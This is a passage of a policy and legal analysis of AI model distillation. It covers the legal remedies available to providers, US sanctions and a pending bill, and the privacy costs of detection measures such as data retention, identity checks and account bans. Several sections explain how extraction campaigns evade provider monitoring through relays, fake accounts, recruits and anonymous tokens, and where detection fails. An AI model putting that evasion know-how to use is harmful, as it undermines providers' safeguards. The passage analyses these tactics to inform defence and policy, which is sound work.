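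The simplest case is a company that accepts the terms, opens an account in its own name and trains a rival model on the answers. American courts generally enforce terms that a customer accepted by clicking a button. Helen Toner said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all concluded that the copying campaigns disclosed in February 2026 broke their terms. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

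A copier who uses fake accounts may still be bound by the provider's contract. In 2022 a federal court found that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and by hiring people who used fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. But a provider has to prove the losses the breach caused, which is difficult when the copier has paid for every token.

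Resale creates a bigger problem, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't stop the company Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. Access through a relay does require someone to log in, but that person is the relay operator or a recruit with a passport, not the customer. The provider can sue the operator or recruit, though they may be hard to find or have no money. It could also sue the customer, arguing that they knowingly induced the relay to break its contract.

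An authorised cloud platform can avoid this gap by making its customers accept the model developer's terms as well as its own. Nobody can do the same for conversation logs, so a laboratory that buys them from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never have accepted the provider's terms for those conversations.

### What if the login worked?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse law, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer used his valid login to look up a number plate for money. The Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't a crime under the Act, because he was entitled to enter that database and his reason for doing so didn't matter. On this reading, a customer who sends permitted queries and then trains a forbidden model has broken a contract but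 hasn't exceeded authorised access. The court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

A ban may make further access unlawful. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had accessed Facebook accounts with the users' permission. Breaking Facebook's terms was not enough by itself to make Power liable, but Power had continued after Facebook sent a letter withdrawing permission and blocked Power's network addresses. A copier who returns through a relay after a ban seems to be in a similar position, and the consent of the relay's account holders might not help. Providers that want to rely on this ruling therefore have a reason to send a formal notice as well as close accounts.

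Just Security suggests that unauthorised-access charges may fit copying campaigns better than trade-secret charges, because the operators deliberately used fraudulent credentials. That seems right for accounts opened under false names to get round a regional block, but less convincing for a genuine customer who lied only about how they would use the answers.

A company that sues under the Act usually also has to show a loss of at least $5,000. In 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had broken the Act by getting others to collect fares from Ryanair's website, but the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair hadn't proved that much loss. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards this loss, so a provider that has to investigate thousands of accounts would probably meet the threshold more easily.

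### Trade secrets and copyright

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's answers, which any customer can buy, don't fit this description well. American law also expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions, but it doesn't allow people to obtain secrets by misrepresentation.

The amount someone collects can matter, though. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a rival had used a program to take more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. An appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. Toner suggests that copying which recreates a competitor's AI training data might similarly count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The case is probably stronger for hidden reasoning traces than for ordinary answers, because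 the provider encrypts the traces and the copier has to defeat that protection. Just Security calls it a novel question whether extracted outputs can be trade secrets.

Copyright is an even weaker basis for a claim. American courts require a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that writing a prompt doesn't normally make someone the author of the result. Even if a model's answer qualified for copyright, OpenAI's terms assign whatever rights it has in the output to the customer, so OpenAI would have no copyright to enforce. Copyright also doesn't protect the methods and facts that a student model learns.

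This weakness may also affect the contract claim. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would restrict copying in the same way as copyright. In 2024 a judge applied this principle against X, formerly Twitter, which had sued Bright Data over posts that X's users had written. A provider could respond by citing an older decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which enforced a licence covering a telephone directory that copyright didn't protect. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in 2024 that, for these reasons, it is doubtful whether AI companies' terms are enforceable, and noted that no developer had yet tried to enforce them by seeking damages or an injunction.

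### Defendants abroad

A provider that wins in court may still collect nothing if the copier has no property in the US. Just Security points out that criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce under any statute. Civil courts can do more if the defendant sells to Americans or relies on American infrastructure. In 2024 an appeals court allowed Motorola to recover profits that the Chinese radio maker Hytera had earned abroad from stolen trade secrets, because Hytera had marketed its radios in the US. Microsoft got a website seized in its case against Storm-2139, even though the named defendants appeared to live in other countries.

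European law is mixed. Under the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, breaking terms of service shouldn't, on its own, lead to criminal liability. The EU's trade-secrets directive permits people to study a product they lawfully hold unless they have a valid duty not to, so a contract may have more force there than in the US. Under the AI Act, developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data, and the official template includes a section on data generated by other models. A company accused of model copying would have to mention such data or risk filing a false summary.

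In theory, a provider could bring a claim under Chinese law. Since October 2025 the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has prohibited companies from obtaining a rival's data by fraud or by evading technical controls. Also in 2025, a Beijing court ruled for the video app Douyin against a company that had copied the structure and parameters of its cartoon-effect model. But an American provider that refuses to serve China might struggle to show that it lost business there. The Chinese government is also unsympathetic. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling distillation a neutral technique and saying the American accusations have no legal basis.

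### What has Washington done?

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. It named no companies (Defense One, 2026). The office promised to share intelligence with American developers and to explore ways to hold copiers accountable, but The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* describes the memorandum as a statement of policy, and it imposed no sanctions. According to Asia Times, the office also conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

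The accusations became more specific in July, when the White House said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). Officials avoided condemning distillation itself. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation.

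The Commerce Department's Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to buy American technology, is the most likely first penalty. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had listed nobody for distillation by mid-October. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military. In November the department suspected a risk of chip diversion and added a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied the allegation (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*).

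A rule that took effect on 19 November may hurt the accused companies more. It covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to slow updates to existing models in the near term. He expects limits on computing to have a major impact on training new flagship models.

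### The model-theft bill

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 to approve an amended version on 22 April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million by 2031.

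The original text of the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the government 180 days to identify foreign copiers and the "fraudulent account network providers" that supply their access, a category that covers many relays. The government would publish a list of the copiers and consider adding them to the Entity List, and it could freeze their American assets. The compulsory Entity List review would apply only to copying after the first assessment, so the 2026 campaigns wouldn't trigger it, but the president could still impose sanctions for them.

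The original definition of an attack covers any unauthorised extraction that breaks terms against using outputs to train another model, and the sanctions could apply to any foreign person who does this, not just companies linked to China. A French start-up that used one honestly registered account to train a small rival model could therefore be sanctioned. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and coordination of the queries, although honest benchmark testing can look much the same.

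Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. The proposal hadn't become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the three bills leaders cleared for the defence package on 3 December all concern chips or the equipment to make them.

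A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them. Its sponsors introduced it in October, and it went to the House science committee (The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026)). In a November report, two House committees also recommended sharing more threat information and imposing consequences for illicit extraction (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

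### National security or protection for incumbents?

Just Security argues for government action because copiers gain a great deal and risk almost nothing. They lose some accounts to bans, and lawsuits can't easily reach them. The Entity List avoids the difficulty with lawsuits, because officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens American interests. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning the executives and relay operators involved, and freezing whole companies' assets only if the copying continues. It also recommends that the government state at each step what a company must do to have the penalties lifted.

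One objection to giving usage policies legal force is that governments would be enforcing rules that companies wrote to keep out competitors. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but doesn't think federal sanctions should depend on private terms, which change often and can ban conduct that poses little security risk. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company, because the public list would probably rely on disclosures from AI companies, which compete directly with the accused companies.

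The House committees say much of China's apparent progress depends on extracted capabilities. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and warns that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example by restricting how American companies sell their products or taking staff away from detecting cyberattacks. Sanctions could also hurt other American businesses. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all use Chinese models.

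Maldonado proposes instead to define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This would cover a company that opened thousands of accounts under false names, while the French start-up's case would be an ordinary contract dispute. It would also be easier to defend against the charge of protecting incumbents, since fraud is wrong whoever the victim is. It might miss laboratories that buy other people's logs, but a law that covered them would also have to deal with the many researchers who download such data in good faith.

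### Can rivals warn each other?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival that a payment card belongs to a copying network is unlikely to break that rule. Agreeing to refuse the same customer is much riskier, because it can look like a boycott.

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, narrow sharing of security information should survive a court's scrutiny, but only after a case-by-case analysis, which makes company lawyers cautious. Toner heard the same in private conversations. Companies already share some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but their legal departments advise them to limit how much they share.

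Toner wants the Justice Department to say clearly that AI companies may coordinate against distillation and other misuse. The department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2014 by declaring that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, and Congress then wrote an exemption into the 2015 law. Just Security proposes that AI companies likewise get guidance first, then a permanent exemption. The 2015 law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The model-theft bill would also let companies report attacks confidentially to the Commerce Department.

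An exemption limited to card numbers, network addresses and repeated prompts would help providers find linked accounts without learning much about each other's business. A broader exemption for anything related to "distillation" would let three dominant companies share information about which start-ups were training models and on what.

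## What do the controls cost honest users?

A provider that finds copiers by comparing prompts, payment cards and passports has to collect the same information from honest customers. A travel firm may not mind, since its hotel reviews are already public. The risk is much greater for a hospital that uses a hosted model to summarise patients' notes, and for an employee who has to send a passport photograph to an unfamiliar company.

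### How long do providers keep prompts?

For most API features, OpenAI keeps prompts, answers and the results of its automated checks for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days as the standard limit for API traffic. Its *API and data retention* says that Anthropic doesn't keep conversation content by default except with its most capable models, so many customers' prompts may be kept for less time. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini API. On Google Cloud, Google generally stores only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, but for up to 90 days. If the travel firm sent its 1,000 daily requests to the Gemini API, Google would hold about 55,000 of them at any time.

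Providers can keep some prompts for much longer. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A false alarm can therefore reduce honest customers' privacy even if Anthropic never restricts their accounts. Courts can also require providers to keep data longer. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would normally have deleted, and the order lasted until September. OpenAI told customers the order didn't affect those with zero-retention agreements.

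Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after returning the response. OpenAI and Anthropic both have to approve the customer first, and both still keep some data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and can still keep flagged chats for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them.

### What zero retention hides from the provider

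These agreements make copying harder to recognise, because a single request rarely reveals it. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. A monitor designed to compare queries over several weeks would have no stored text to use. Khilar's timing method might still work, because it doesn't use the text.

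When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made 30 days of data retention a condition of use. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic, so the logs can also protect honest customers. But Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them.

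Anthropic changed course within three months. Under its new system, customers can store the logs in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for the Fable and Mythos models, but eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention while the company introduces the new system. With OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

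Both systems should work well for a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key. They seem less suited to catching a customer who is copying the model. Anthropic's alerts about the copying would go to that same customer, and a category and a severity level would give OpenAI little to compare with other accounts. Approving each customer reduces this risk, but an approved customer may serve many other people. OpenAI makes such customers responsible for their users' compliance, so it relies on them to notice copying that it can't see.

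### Who holds the passport photographs?

Identity checks create another store of sensitive data, often at an outside company. Persona holds the IDs and selfies from Anthropic's checks and lets Anthropic's staff view them, for example to decide an appeal. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the system turns the selfie into a facial geometry template, a set of measurements to match against the photograph on the ID. Because customers can't change their faces, a leak of this data would be harder to remedy than a leaked API key, which they can replace in a minute.

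Under EU data-protection law, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. Anthropic is normally a processor for API prompts, so the hospital is responsible for having a lawful reason to send patients' notes. Anthropic is the controller for identity documents, so it must collect no more than it needs, delete the documents once it no longer needs them, and bind Persona by contract. It must also report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

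The law gives extra protection to facial templates that identify someone, and the controller usually needs the person's explicit consent to process them. That consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if refusing means losing a tool the person needs for work. In its explanation of the checks, Anthropic says it decides how long Persona keeps the data but doesn't specify a period.

In February 2026, security researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on a publicly accessible server. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the files described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that linked people to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said that these were options and that not every client needed all of them. In *Post-incident review*, Persona's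 director of security, Harris (2026), writes that the files only made its website code easier to read and that the test server held no customer data. If so, the incident is better evidence of what Persona can do with someone's ID than of whether it keeps IDs safe.

Some of the distrust concerns Persona's investors. Founders Fund, the venture firm led by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, but Song says Persona has no relationship with Palantir or with the US immigration agency ICE. The chat platform Discord stopped using Persona after testing it for less than a month. A deleted version of Discord's help page said data from the checks might be stored for up to seven days, but Song says Persona deleted it immediately after each one.

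A 2025 breach at another of Discord's contractors did far more harm, giving hackers the government IDs of more than 70,000 users. Discord blamed the customer-service company 5CA and said the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. Deleting documents after an automated check may therefore not protect people who fail it, because they may have to send the documents again to a human reviewer.

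### Honest work that looks like copying

Khilar's methods couldn't distinguish a company's benchmark tests or shared work queue from a copying campaign. When copiers are rare, even an accurate monitor may flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones. An academic who sends hundreds of versions of one query to measure what a model has memorised could also come under suspicion.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often providers ban people by mistake. According to the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. Only 3.6% of bans led to an appeal, and about 3.3% of appeals succeeded. The July edition gives 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. If Anthropic overturned the same share of these bans, it would restore about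 13,000 accounts.

These figures cover every kind of violation, and they can't show the true error rate. Someone running 5,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, which lowers the share of bans overturned. But an honest customer may also switch to another company's model instead of appealing, so wrongful bans probably outnumber successful appeals.

A mistaken suspension can stop a whole company's work. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Anthropic mentioned policy violations without specifying any, and later restored access. The suspension was apparently a false positive from an automated system, though that system may not have been looking for copying. Tom's Hardware quotes a complaint that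 the only way to appeal was a Google Form, which other users said they had been filling in for months without success.

Anthropic asks banned users to log in to the banned account and complete an appeal form. Google says it may first contact a Gemini API customer or temporarily limit their access, and that it closes accounts only as a last resort. Its suspension and closure notices include an appeal link. In the forum thread *Unresolved outlier after early-March appeals*, a user says Google suspended them the day after they connected an outside coding tool to its Antigravity service, which they hadn't known was against the rules. They were still waiting more than 17 days later, and another user in the thread had been waiting seven weeks. These users may well have broken Google's terms, but seven weeks is a long suspension for a mistake that a warning might have corrected.

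Providers could keep the details secret from copiers and still tell a customer whether the problem was payment, location or suspected copying, and promise that a person will look at the case within a day or two. An honest company would then know which evidence to send, and a copier would learn little from the word "location".

### A safe harbour for researchers

Researchers sometimes break a provider's rules on purpose to do useful work. Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films. He opened two more accounts to continue the work, and Midjourney banned those too. Banning repeat accounts is one of the main defences against copying, but here it also stopped someone from checking the company's claims.

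Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for reporting vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies may struggle to tell researchers from people posing as researchers, so universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, or independent reviewers could hear their appeals.

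Copiers would try to exploit such a scheme, since Anthropic has already found fraudulent accounts in its security research programmes. Query limits could make it less attractive to them, because testing whether a model was trained on one author's book may take a few hundred requests, while a large copying campaign takes millions. A researcher who needed a higher limit could explain why.

Companies have since offered narrower protection. Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty paid up to $25,000 to invited researchers who found ways round its safety filters. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard terms that let AI developers authorise good-faith testing and promise not to take legal action over it. A company can choose what its programme covers, so these measures help people who look for flaws it wants to find much more than they help an author who wants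 to know whether it trained on their work.

### Shut out by country or document

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse digital IDs and temporary paper documents in their identity checks. This makes forgery harder but also excludes people waiting for a replacement licence or who fled their country without a passport. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Most of them aren't trying to open an API account, but requiring identity checks for ordinary chat would exclude many more people.

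A small mistake can leave a user unable to complete verification. ryanlldridge, a user of OpenAI's developer forum, submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical document. OpenAI's system rejected it, and the user then learned that verification was no longer available to their organisation. OpenAI says it can't manually override verification results.

Identity checks may also exclude honest users who live in a supported country but hold an ID from an unsupported one. OpenAI may block accounts that use its API from outside its list of supported countries, and its identity check requires an ID issued by a country on that list. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether a Russian ID would be accepted, since Russia isn't on the list, and another user could only suggest trying it. OpenAI accepts residence permits, so a Russian programmer living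 in Germany could probably verify with a German permit, but one who had just arrived might not have a suitable document.

Regional blocks may also help copiers hide, because honest people who use a relay when they can't open an account add ordinary traffic that conceals the copying. The relay's operator can keep their prompts longer than the provider would.

### A cap without a name

Providers could limit each person's use without learning which requests are theirs. They would replace the API key with anonymous credentials, which prove that someone is entitled to use a service without revealing who they are. The simplest kind is a single-use token with a blind signature, a technique David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. To allow each verified person 1,000 requests a day, a provider could issue them 1,000 tokens a day.

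The provider checks the customer's identity once before issuing the tokens. The customer's software then generates 1,000 random serial numbers and disguises each one before sending it to the provider to sign. In an example with very small numbers, both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 33, and the provider's public exponent is 3 and its secret exponent is 7.

- The customer chooses the serial number 5 and the disguise 2, and sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
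- The provider signs this by calculating 7⁷, which leaves 28.
- The customer divides by the disguise to get 14, the provider's signature on 5.

Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. But the provider has seen only 7 and 28, and it can't link them to this serial number because a different serial number with a different disguise could have produced the same 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret exponent.

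To use a token, the customer attaches the serial number and signature to a request. The provider can confirm that it signed the token for a verified customer, but can't tell which one. The customer also has to hide their network address, for example by sending the request through an independent proxy.

The provider detects overuse by keeping a list of spent serial numbers and refusing any that appear again. If it changes its signing key every day, old tokens expire and nobody can save them up.

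Other designs identify anyone who cheats. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that produces a fixed number of tokens in each period. Using a token twice reveals its owner. Each token corresponds to a secret line whose height at *x* = 0 is the customer's identity number. Suppose the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. When the customer first uses the token, the provider asks for the height at *x* = 2 and receives 13. Many lines pass through that point, so the answer doesn't identify anyone. If the customer uses the token again, the provider asks for the height at *x* = 5 and receives 22. The slope is (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, so the height at *x* = 0 is 13 − (3 × 2) = 7, the customer's number. A cryptographic proof accompanies each answer, so the customer can't lie about the height.

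Companies already use the simpler tokens. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for iPhones and Macs, authorises requests with blind-signed, single-use credentials. In February 2025 the paid search engine Kagi began letting subscribers search with Privacy Pass tokens, which prove that someone has a subscription without revealing whose it is. In October 2025 Cloudflare proposed using newer anonymous credentials to limit AI agents. One version holds a balance and can deduct a different amount for each request, which would suit language models better than a limit on the number of requests.

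Anonymous tokens keep the cap on each person but remove much of the evidence that providers use to find copying campaigns:

| What the provider wants to do | With accounts | With anonymous tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cap one person's requests | Yes, if nobody can open extra accounts | Yes, if nobody can collect extra tokens |
| Refuse a request because of its content | Yes | Yes |
| Compare all of today's traffic with the past | Yes | Yes |
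| Examine one customer's queries together | Yes | No |
| Find accounts that share work or change topic together | Sometimes | No |
| Ban the person behind a suspicious request | Yes | No, unless the design adds a way to do it |

Suppose a relay's operator wants ten million answers and recruits people who can each send 1,000 requests a day. If the provider bans each account after four days, the operator needs 2,500 recruits. With anonymous tokens, the provider can't tell which recruits to ban, so 100 recruits can collect all ten million answers in 100 days. Honest customers could also sell their unused tokens to the operator, and the provider wouldn't know whose they were.

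The customer's privacy isn't complete either, because someone still has to check their identity before issuing the tokens, and the text of a prompt may reveal who wrote it. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) considers a provider that serves every request faithfully but compares anonymous prompts with the writing of its registered users. The provider tries to work out whether one of them is the author and, if so, which. An employee who mentions their project, city and job title may be easy to identify.

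A provider could compromise by giving each customer a new random pseudonym every day. It could then examine up to 1,000 of a heavy user's queries together and block that pseudonym for the rest of the day, but it couldn't build a record of the customer over several months. A day's queries would be enough to run a test like PRADA on a copier who used the full allowance. The scheme would do little against a relay that sent six requests a day from each of several thousand accounts.
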